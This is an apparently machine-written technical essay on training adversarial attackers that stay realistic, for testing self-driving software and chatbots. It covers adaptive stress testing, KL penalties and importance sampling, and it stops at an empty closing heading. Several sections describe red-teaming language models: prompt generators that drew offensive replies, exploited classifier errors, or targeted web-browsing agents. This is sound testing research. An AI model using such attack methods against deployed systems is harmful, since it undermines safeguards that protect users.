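# Keeping learned attackers realistic while they still defeat their target

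## Why learned attackers drift into implausible behaviour

A learned attacker is a program that engineers train to cause failures in another system, called the target. If the target is an autonomous car's driving software, the attacker controls something else on the road, such as a pedestrian or another vehicle. If the target is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the attacker writes text for it to read.

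Engineers build attackers because serious failures are rare and ordinary testing seldom finds them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular traffic simulators move the other road users by simple rules or by replaying recordings. Simulators that learn from real driving look more lifelike, but *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that they produce few dangerous moments because the recordings contain few. A program that searches for failures finds many more, but a lot of them would never happen in reality.

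Most of these attackers come out of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, the surroundings change, and the program receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode: say, from the moment a car comes into view until it has either passed the crosswalk or hit someone. After a batch of episodes the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. It tries to maximise the expected total

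$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The simplest attacker receives only a disruption reward, which is 1 if the target fails during the episode and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, J is then the probability that the target fails, so it does not depend on how the failure happens.

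### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated an autonomous car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty road. The car's software is a simple formula for following the vehicle in front at a safe distance, adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The car therefore brakes and stops for people who are crossing. The attacker sets the pedestrian's acceleration at every time step and can also add noise to the car's sensor readings. If an episode ends without a collision, the attacker loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre still separating the pedestrian and the car.

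An attacker rewarded only for collisions can cause them in two ways. The pedestrian can exploit a real fault, such as a sensor error or a gap in the car's rules that makes it brake too late, but these opportunities are rare and need the right timing. Or the pedestrian can step out, let the car stop, and walk into it. This almost always works, needs no weakness in the car, and earns the same reward. Trial and error will usually find the second way first. Each success makes the behaviour more likely to be repeated, and once the policy collects the full reward nearly every time, it has nothing to gain from looking for a fault. A distance penalty like the one above, which Koren and colleagues added to speed up training, probably makes the problem worse because it favours moving towards the car whatever the car is doing.

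Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, saw this drift in a version of the crosswalk scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. They counted any approach to within half a metre as a failure. The pedestrians caused all 25 failures that the search found, typically by closing in on a lead car that had already stopped well short of the crosswalk. This did not test collision reward alone, because their reward, like that of Koren and colleagues, also penalised the attacker for improbable movements (a method called adaptive stress testing). The penalty did not prevent the drift, probably because reaching a stationary car takes no very unusual movement.

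*Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020) trains one car to attack another and rewards it for speed, closeness and collision. The paper reports that without three further reward terms, including a penalty for straying far from its course, the attacking car learned to circle in the roadway at top speed and block the other car's route.

By contrast, *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) uses a reward meant to produce a believable pedestrian. The pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the far pavement, loses 120 for being hit, and loses 3 for coming within three metres of a vehicle. Small rewards for progress add up to 5 points over a full crossing. This gives the pedestrian good reason to keep clear of a stopped car but no reason to look for the car's faults, so testers cannot simply replace an attacker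 with this pedestrian.

### A generator of prompts

Text leaves even more room for drift. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained one language model to write opening questions for a chatbot, and rewarded it when a classifier (a further model that labels text) rated the chatbot's reply as offensive. "Red teaming" is the practice of attacking a system in order to find its weak points before others do. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the basic aim as

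$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\ y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

The attacker π writes a prompt x, the target p returns a reply y, and R(y) scores how harmful the reply is. Because R depends only on the reply, a fluent question and a jumble of words get the same score if they produce the same reply.

The attacker starts as an ordinary language model, so its first prompts read well. Training then makes rewarded prompts more likely, but no part of the reward is for keeping sentences coherent.

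A learned attacker can become repetitive while its prompts are still readable. In the most aggressive run by Perez and colleagues, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, against 3.7% for a generator without any training on the task. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible" and were variations on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. The questions were still well formed, partly because an extra term in the objective kept the attacker near its starting point.

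In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) show that drift can ruin an attack as well as its realism. They trained a prompt generator against GPT-2-xl, an early OpenAI model, with a reward for toxic completions and a bonus for variety. When they removed the bonus, the prompts shrank to little more than the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew a toxic completion. In a second experiment, against a version of GPT-3, removing the bonus left 61 of 100 sampled prompts identical. Even with the bonus, the generator produced prompts that a person would be unlikely to type, such as "Republicans are accusing Republicans Republicans of using claims that Russians".

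The same experiments exposed a problem that does not arise in the crosswalk example. A simulator can compute whether a car touched a pedestrian, but another model judges whether a reply is toxic or false, and it can be wrong. When Casper and colleagues took their reward from a classifier trained on a ready-made set of true and false claims, the generator drifted into violent and nonsensical text. It had learned mostly to exploit the classifier's errors rather than to make the target say false things. The classifier labelled 95% of the resulting completions false, yet they showed no apparent tendency to be untrue, and many made no claim that could be true or false.

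Adding a second classifier to catch nonsense helps up to a point. Hong and colleagues used a gibberish detector to estimate the probability that a prompt was gibberish, and subtracted that probability from the reward. Most of their attacker's prompts then passed. *GenBreak* (2025), an attacker aimed at image generators, used the same detector. After long training, its prompts began to fill with stray punctuation, which the detector did not flag as gibberish.

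### What the attack is for

How much any of this matters depends on why somebody wanted the attack.

Learned attackers are most often used to find faults that will turn up in use. Realism matters most for this purpose, because an engineer who chases a failure that no user will trigger has wasted the time. Perez and colleagues asked for well-formed natural language because they wanted test cases to represent failures that users may encounter.

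Large laboratories now build such requirements into the reward. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company's largest reinforcement learning runs of its kind. Many of its targets are AI agents that browse the web or read email. The attacker may alter something an outsider could plausibly control, such as part of a web page, but not the search tool that fetched the page. An attack that breaks the rules earns zero reward. When the aim is to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, a filter also rejects attacks that do not resemble plausible user conversations.

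The second purpose is to make training data. Engineers let the attacker produce hard cases, train the target on them, and repeat. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write this for driving as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_\theta, \phi')\right]$$

Here θ is the parameters of the car's policy, ψ is those of the attacker, φ′ is the traffic scene the attacker produces, and J is the car's total reward in that scene. If the inner minimum is unrestrained, the attacker tends to produce scenes in which the car crashes whatever it does. Every action then leads to the same large penalty, so training cannot favour better actions over worse ones. According to Mei and colleagues, a car trained on such scenes becomes far too cautious, or its training collapses.

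Above all, then, training data should contain failures that the target could have avoided. Lifelike behaviour does not guarantee this, as Mei and colleagues observe, because a manoeuvre can be rational for the other driver and still leave the car no reasonable way out. Some odd behaviour is probably acceptable in training as long as the car can learn a way out, though a car that practises only against pedestrians who behave strangely may learn to drive strangely itself.

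The third purpose is to bound the worst case, and realism can hinder this. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sets aside attacks that append unreadable strings to a prompt. It describes these as useful for understanding the limits of a model's robustness, and reserves realistic attacks for finding weaknesses and for training. *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2023) deliberately models a pedestrian for extreme and unlikely scenarios, on the grounds that realistic pedestrians seldom expose a car's weaknesses in them.

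A target that withstood every possible attack would also withstand the realistic ones. But a trained attacker never tries every possible attack, so its results give only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

One attacker often serves more than one of these purposes. Wallace and colleagues use theirs both to measure OpenAI's models and to train them. Realism trades off against attack strength whichever purpose comes first. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this as a recurring tension in driving research, where optimising for the attack alone can give unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism constraints may weaken the attack.

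### Six meanings of "plausible"

Researchers mean at least six different things by a "plausible" attack, and the pedestrian who walks into a stopped car meets some of those definitions.

| Meaning | What it requires | Walking into a stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | The attack stays within what real bodies and vehicles can do. | Passes |
| Probable | The attack has a fair chance of occurring under some statistical model of the world. | Depends on the model |
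| Close to normal behaviour | The attacker acts much as people do in recorded data. | Fails |
| Not the attacker's fault | Under a stated set of rules, responsibility for the failure lies with the target. | Fails |
| Avoidable by the target | Some possible policy of the target would have prevented the failure. | Fails once the car has stopped |
| Convincing to a judge | A person or a model that examines the attack takes it for real. | Unclear |

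Koren and colleagues modelled the pedestrian's accelerations as random values scattered around zero, so that on average a pedestrian holds course. The model does not include the car's position, so it rates veering into a stationary car as just as probable as veering into empty road. If the veer is gentle, the attack can come out as fairly probable. A model that captured how people walk around cars would rate the same movement as very unlikely. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the real distribution could depend on the vehicle's position and the pedestrian's attention.

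Whether the car could have avoided the collision depends on the moment from which we start counting. Once the car has stopped, it can do little except reverse away. If we count from the start of the episode, the car could have avoided the collision by never going near the crosswalk, but nobody wants a car that drives that way. A judge watching a recording might well think the pedestrian was someone looking at a phone.

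Researchers usually pick a few of the six criteria. Cui and colleagues require a valid test scene to carry a high risk of collision if nobody reacts, to be solvable by a competent driver, and to keep human-like motion, but they have no requirement about fault.

An attack can do well on most of the six at once, as in one of Koren and colleagues' crosswalk set-ups. The pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the car's lane, compared with two metres in the set-up described as the pedestrian's fault. The attacker hardly intervenes. The pedestrian walks more or less straight ahead and the car hits them, because its software ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. The collision is physically possible, probable even under a crude model, and the result of ordinary walking. Koren and colleagues blame the car and propose extending its sensing beyond the kerb. The reward was the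 same in the two-metre set-up, but they wrote that the collision there gives the designer no insight into how to improve the car.

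## Rewarding attacks for being probable

Adaptive stress testing, the method that penalised improbable movements in Koren and colleagues' crosswalk experiment, began with aircraft. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe that in many settings a failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. An engineer therefore wants to know which failures are likely.

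### From a probability to a reward

The method needs a simulator that contains the target, and a model of disturbances. A disturbance is anything random in the target's surroundings that the attacker gets to set, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of pace. The disturbance model p(x | s) gives the probability of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. Engineers write it from expert knowledge or fit it to data. The attacker's problem is then

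$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to}\quad s_T \in E$$

where T is the step at which the episode ends and E is the set of states that count as failures. In words: among all the sequences of disturbances that end in failure, find the most probable one.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so it cannot maximise this product directly. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of logarithms. Because the logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, the sequence with the largest sum also has the largest product.

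That leaves the condition that the episode must end in failure, and a large penalty takes its place. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a general recipe for the reward. Without its optional extras it comes to

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the target has failed} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time runs out with no failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

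The third line is the plausibility term, the part of the reward that keeps the attacker's behaviour believable. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this term reduces the attacker's total reward at each step, and reduces it more for rarer disturbances. Reaching a failure gives zero reward, but it stops these reductions and avoids the penalty α. The distance d measures how far the episode ended from a failure, for instance the gap between pedestrian and car, and β sets how much that distance matters. The discount factor should be 1, since otherwise a late disturbance would reduce the total reward less than an identical early one.

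*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) gives the purest version of the reward, in which the penalty for a safe ending is infinite, so no amount of probability can make up for a missing failure. But an attacker would learn very little from an infinite penalty, because a near miss would score as badly as a wide one. The reward used in practice therefore has a finite penalty, α, and a distance term that penalizes near misses less.

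α still has to exceed the cost of the failure that the engineer hopes to find. At the crosswalk, with the pedestrian starting two metres from the middle of the car's lane, the best collision cost the attacker 62 points. Had a safe ending cost only 50, the attacker would have done better to let the pedestrian walk on undisturbed and accept the 50. With a penalty of 10,000 or more, it has no such option.

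In theory, any α above that level gives the same best attack, but results can differ in training. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried four values against the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, the software that chooses its path. With α at 500, 45% of episodes ended in a collision and the average log-probability was −2,465. With α at 10,000, 96% ended in a collision, but the average log-probability fell to −5,360. The trend between those values was not steady (1,000 gave the most probable disturbances of the four), and each run lasted only 300 episodes, so part of this may be chance. Still, a very large penalty probably obscures the differences in probability while the attacker is learning.

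### Aircraft first, then pedestrians

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The attacker controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The model of ordinary flying came from radar records of United States airspace.

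The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the attacker could not see. Lee and colleagues had the attacker choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so a search can return to a promising point and try something different from there. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the branches that have scored best.

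A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Lee and colleagues also tried plain Monte Carlo simulation for two aircraft, drawing disturbances at random from the model. It found no failures in the same computing time.

One of the three-aircraft failures exposed a real flaw. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases it instructed all three to climb at the same rate, which kept them level with each other as they converged. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it.

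Other failures revealed less about the system. In some, two aircraft were about to pass at different heights when one suddenly manoeuvred towards the other, too late for any warning to help. Lee and colleagues concede that pilots do this even more rarely than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other. I expect any attacker with this reward to find failures like these, because the reward penalises a behaviour too little when the model overestimates its probability.

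Another version of the method rewards a failure in one system and penalises a failure in another that faces the same random seeds. Across 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 sequences that defeated ACAS X but not its predecessor, TCAS, and 39 that defeated only TCAS. The comparison discards encounters that no system could survive, because those would defeat both.

Koren and colleagues applied the method to cars and replaced the tree search with a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning. They ran both the tree search and the policy on three versions of the crosswalk scene. Because the failure step earns zero reward, the total reward for a successful attack measures only how improbable its disturbances were. A total of zero means that the attacker did nothing unusual.

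| Scene | Tree search | Tree search, sensor noise set to zero afterwards | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres away | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 metres away | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The neural network also needed far less simulation than the tree search, taking 800,000 steps in the first scene compared with 491 million. In that scene, the tree search had the pedestrian almost stop and then turn hard into the car, while the network found a smoother path that needed less acceleration.

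The network scored the collision that was the car's fault at −1.7 and the one that was the pedestrian's fault at −62, so the plausibility term did distinguish between them. It could not prevent the second attack because the attacker cannot choose where the pedestrian starts, and from two metres away this was the most probable collision it could find. A tester can use the scores to compare starting positions and set aside those from which even the best attack scores poorly. Koren and colleagues instead proposed counting only collisions that are the car's fault.

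### Short, sharp failures

Multiplying probabilities can favor an attack with one rare disturbance over an attack with many common ones. Suppose one attack needs a single disturbance of probability 0.01, with everything else going as expected, and another needs ten disturbances of probability 0.5 each. The second attack has probability 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001, so the first is about ten times as probable, although no single step of the second would be surprising.

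In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) found that an attack making larger changes can be more probable overall than one making smaller changes. They attacked a neural network that steers a small aircraft along a taxiway in a flight simulator, using one camera image per second. The attacker altered the brightness of the pixels, and succeeded if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centre line. With changes of up to 0.028 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), it needed 26 steps, for a total log-probability of −126. With changes of up to 0.040, it needed only 11 steps, for a total of −98. Each step with the larger changes lowered the total by nearly twice as much, but the attack needed fewer than half as many steps. The trend was not smooth, since changes of up to 0.035 took 21 steps and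 scored −148, lower than either.

Whether an attacker scores better with one sharp push or several gentle ones depends on the shape of the disturbance model. Many of these studies use a Gaussian, the bell curve, under which the penalty for a disturbance grows with the square of its size. Ignoring a fixed penalty per step, one push of ten standard deviations incurs a penalty of 50 points, while ten pushes of one standard deviation incur 5 in total. An attacker can therefore score much better under a Gaussian by spreading out its effort, provided that the small pushes add up to a failure.

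Koren and colleagues modelled their pedestrian with a Gaussian but penalised each action by log(1 + M) instead of using its actual log-probability. M is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between the chosen action and the expected one. This penalty reverses the ranking. The single large push now gets a penalty of log 11, or about 2.4, and the ten small ones get a total of 10 × log 2, or about 6.9. The researchers describe the penalty as a proxy for probability, and it ranks single actions correctly. But it can rank whole sequences differently from their actual probabilities, and it gives too small a penalty to the sudden lunges that look least like a person crossing a road.

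A search may also fail to find the best sequence. Julian and colleagues let one attacker choose between two strengths of disturbance at each step, and another choose among six, including the same two. With the limit at 0.035, the first attacker found a failure that scored −148. The second could have chosen the same sequence, but it returned a failure that took 46 steps and scored −250. The method looks for the most likely failure, but usually nobody can check whether it has found it.

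### Disturbances that come in runs

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is correct only if the disturbances are independent, meaning that once the state is known, the disturbance at one step doesn't help predict the next. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, as do Julian and colleagues.

Real disturbances often persist. Suppose that a sensor misplaces a pedestrian in one reading out of every hundred. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if the cause is usually dirt on the lens, so that after one wrong reading the next is wrong nine times out of ten, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0066. The independent model underestimates the probability of this sequence by a factor of more than 60 million, so an attacker rewarded according to that model's probabilities will avoid a failure that a dirty lens could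 realistically cause.

The taxiway example shows how this might matter. The attacker succeeded by darkening the painted lines at the taxiway's edge and steering the aircraft across the centre line through a gap between the dashes. A real skid mark or puddle that hid a line would stay where it was, so its improbability would count only once, but the attacker was penalised for the darkening every second.

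The assumption can also err the other way, by making unrealistic motion too probable. If each acceleration is independent of the last, a pedestrian who jerks forwards and backwards ten times a second, as no human body does, is as probable as one who leans steadily in one direction with the same force.

Even the length of a time step can change the penalty for an improbable attack. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer searched for failures in a crude simulator with half-second steps, then transferred them to a finer one with tenth-of-a-second steps by repeating each action five times. If the disturbance model for a single step stays the same, the attacker is now penalized five times for a push that was penalized once before, although the pedestrian moves in the same way. A disturbance model therefore needs recalibrating whenever the time step changes.

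Warner and colleagues modeled sensor noise as a Gaussian whose spread grows with distance, rather than measuring the noise of a real sensor. They treated the model as a requirement, reasoning that a sensor whose errors are no larger should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This avoids expensive measurement, but the requirement limits the size of the errors and not how long they last. A sensor with small, persistent errors could therefore meet it and still be more dangerous than the simulated one.

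### Probable and typical

The single most probable sequence of events is often one that hardly ever happens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about ten million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But it almost never occurs, because it is only one sequence, while more than 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads. Information theorists call the sequences with 60 heads typical.

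Sensor noise works the same way. If each error has a mean of zero, the most likely sequence has no error at any step, which never happens with real sensors.

An attacker penalized for improbable actions will therefore remove all the noise it does not need. The neural network did this in the crosswalk experiment. The tree search could not, because it chose random seeds and never hit exactly zero, and its small leftover noise accounts for the difference between −131 and −71 in the first scene. Koren and colleagues treat this noise as a shortcoming of the tree search, and by the method's own objective they are right. But an engineer who looked at the two recordings might find the noisy one more believable.

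Rewarding probable attacks also affects what the test covers. The simulated car had a filter for smoothing out noisy readings, and an attack with perfectly clean readings barely tests it. A failure that needs both a badly timed pedestrian and ordinary sensor noise would incur an extra penalty for the noise, so it would score lower than a failure that needs only the pedestrian.

### One failure or all of them

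Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three goals for a tester: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is overall. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats finding failures and estimating their probability as distinct techniques. Adaptive stress testing is used to find the most likely failure.

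Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the likeliest failure is worth knowing partly because every other failure is at most as likely. This bound applies to each failure separately and puts no useful limit on their total probability. Suppose that one sequence of disturbances causes a crash with probability one in a million, and that a different weakness of the car leads to a crash through a million other sequences, each with probability one in a hundred million. Together, those million sequences cause a crash one time in a hundred. A search for the single likeliest failure would report the first sequence, even though the second weakness is ten thousand times more likely to cause a crash.

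To find both, a tester has to draw samples from the distribution of failures:

$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{failure}) \propto \mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\; p(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is a whole sequence of disturbances, and the indicator **1** is 1 if the sequence ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The formula keeps every sequence that causes a failure, in proportion to its ordinary probability. This deals with typicality as well, because samples have ordinary amounts of noise.

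Drawing such samples is hard. Random simulation almost never produces a failure, and *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) criticizes searches for an extreme or most likely example because they tend to settle on just one. Recent work often uses diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learn to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles their training examples. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains one to produce sensor errors that make a car crash at a four-way intersection. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) measures how often its samplers cause a collision, how well the samples match the most common kinds of failure in the true distribution, and how much of that distribution's full range they cover.

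Warner and colleagues compare the two approaches in a scene where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Their diffusion sampler starts from random error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to another vehicle, retrains on those, draws new sequences and repeats.

| Method | Episodes | Collisions | Mean log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
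|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion sampler | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

Adaptive stress testing caused a collision almost every time it tried. But the sampler's collisions were much more probable, about as probable as ordinary noise, even though adaptive stress testing is designed to find probable failures. The trained attacker's errors were also repetitive, falling into three clusters. They included a push to the right before each collision that did nothing to cause it, since the collision needed a push to the left. The reward doesn't encourage this wasted push, so it looks like a failure of training that a longer search or better settings might have removed.

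The sampler's 3.1% comes to only nine collisions, which is weak evidence of how varied they are. By Warner and colleagues' braking calculation, the truck could have avoided five of the nine. The first method is probably better for an engineer who wants to show quickly that the truck can crash, but nine likely failures may be more useful than 280 copies of an unlikely one for deciding what to fix.

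### Turning attacks into a crash rate

The methods so far penalize the attacker during training for improbable attacks. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead let their attacker stage rare events as often as is useful, then use importance sampling to correct for their increased frequency.

Let P(x) be the probability of an episode x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in test traffic, where the attacker intervenes. Let A be the set of episodes in which the tested car crashes. The ordinary crash rate is

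$$\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}_A(x) \;=\; \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_A(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over test episodes in which each crash counts as the likelihood ratio, P(x)/q(x), instead of 1. If drivers make a dangerous lane change once in 10,000 opportunities and the attacker makes it once in 10, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In the basic experiment, each episode was 400 metres of driving on a simulated two-lane highway. The car crashed in 0.321% of the test episodes, compared with about one in 6.3 million episodes of ordinary simulated traffic (1.58 × 10⁻⁷). Each test crash therefore counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of an ordinary crash. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million episodes in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the test traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. In a simulation of a busy German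 roundabout, the number of episodes needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

An episode's likelihood ratio is a product over every manoeuvre of every vehicle, so if the attacker alters many of them, a few crashes with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues had already found a way round this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). In their method, most vehicles behave normally most of the time, and only a selected vehicle at a selected moment does something hostile. Everywhere else P and q are equal, so the ratio is 1 and doesn't affect the product. They justify this partly with accident statistics from the United States, where about 91.5% of fatal injuries in traffic crashes in 2018 came from crashes that involved only one or two vehicles.

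The 2023 attacker learns when to intervene from an unusual reward:

$$r(x) = -\,\mathbf{1}_A(x)\; W_\pi(x)\; W_b(x)$$

W_π is the likelihood ratio under the policy in training, and W_b is the ratio under a second, fixed policy that generates the training episodes. Each crash earns the attacker a negative reward, but the fixed policy determines how often crashes occur during training. The attacker can therefore improve its score only by making W_π small, which it does by making those crashes more frequent in its own test traffic. Since its probabilities must add up to one, it cannot raise all of them without limit. Averaged over the training episodes, the reward equals minus the sum of P²/q over all crashes, and the smaller that sum, the less the final estimate fluctuates. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to P among crashes and zero elsewhere. The ideal attacker would therefore draw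 its attacks from the distribution of failures in the previous section. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train towards a relaxed version of this ideal.

When Feng and colleagues let the policy generate its own training episodes, crashes in the test traffic became much more frequent, but the estimated crash rate was too low. A tester who looked only at the number of crashes would have mistaken this for success.

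Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning struggled to start learning. Feng and colleagues dropped every step where no crash was imminent and trained on the rest. In a simpler task, where the attacker received 20 points per crash, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The attacker then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data never improved.

The result estimates the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic, and it applies to real roads only as far as the simulated traffic matches real traffic. The 2021 version built its traffic from recordings of highway driving in Michigan, in daylight and on dry roads. It sorted manoeuvres into 33 kinds, counted how often drivers chose each one in a given situation, and assumed that all vehicles choose independently at each step. If two drivers tend to go for the same gap at the same moment, or to yield to each other,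 both P and the crash rate will be wrong, and weighting can't correct the error.

Importance sampling also cannot account for a kind of crash that the test traffic never produces, since there are no examples to weight. Feng and colleagues checked for this by simulating 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic and comparing the rate of each type of crash with the rate estimated from the test traffic. The rates agreed within the precision of the estimates. That check would be impractical with a slower simulator or a target that crashes even less often.

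## Keeping an attacker close to a model of normal behaviour

Adaptive stress testing mostly uses simple disturbance models, such as a bell curve for a pedestrian's acceleration. Nobody can write down such a curve for the sentences people type to a chatbot, but a language model provides a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a prompt gives the probability of the whole prompt. Engineers can therefore use an ordinary language model as a reference model, meaning a model of normal behaviour learned from data, and penalise the attacker for departing from it.

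The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL penalty. For an attacker π and a reference model π_ref it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The fraction is how many times more often the attacker writes prompt x than the reference model does. The formula averages the logarithm of that fraction over the prompts the attacker writes. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the attacker ever writes something the reference model could never produce. The attacker then maximises

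$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where R(x) is the average disruption reward for prompt x and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Summing over every possible prompt is infeasible, so training samples prompts from the attacker and subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from its reward at each token. If the attacker gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the penalty is β log 50, or about 3.9β.

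### The best attacker under the penalty

The attacker with the highest J has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this attacker is the best, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into J makes the reference model cancel:

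$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every attacker. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

Suppose there are just three possible prompts. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and they earn harm scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The best attacker depends heavily on β:

| β | Common, harmless prompt | Less common, half harmful | Rare, fully harmful | Average harm | KL divergence |
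|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 15% | 0.3% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 53% | 7% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.998 | 6.9 |

An extra reward of Δ makes up for a prompt being exp(Δ/β) times rarer. The reward difference between a harmless and a fully harmful prompt is 1, which makes up for a factor of only 2.7 when β is 1, 22,000 when β is 0.1, and 485 million when β is 0.05. Multiplying every harm score by ten has the same effect on the best attacker as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward.

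The penalty has two parts, and one of them is familiar:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)] + \beta H(\pi)$$

The first part is the plausibility term of adaptive stress testing. The second is the entropy H, which measures how widely the attacker spreads its choices. With the first part alone and a β of 0.1, the best attacker in the example would write the rare prompt every time. Adding the entropy makes it divide its attempts among several prompts. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance that a prompt causes a failure, and β is 1, the best attacker draws prompts from the distribution of failures described earlier.

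### What the penalty leaves free

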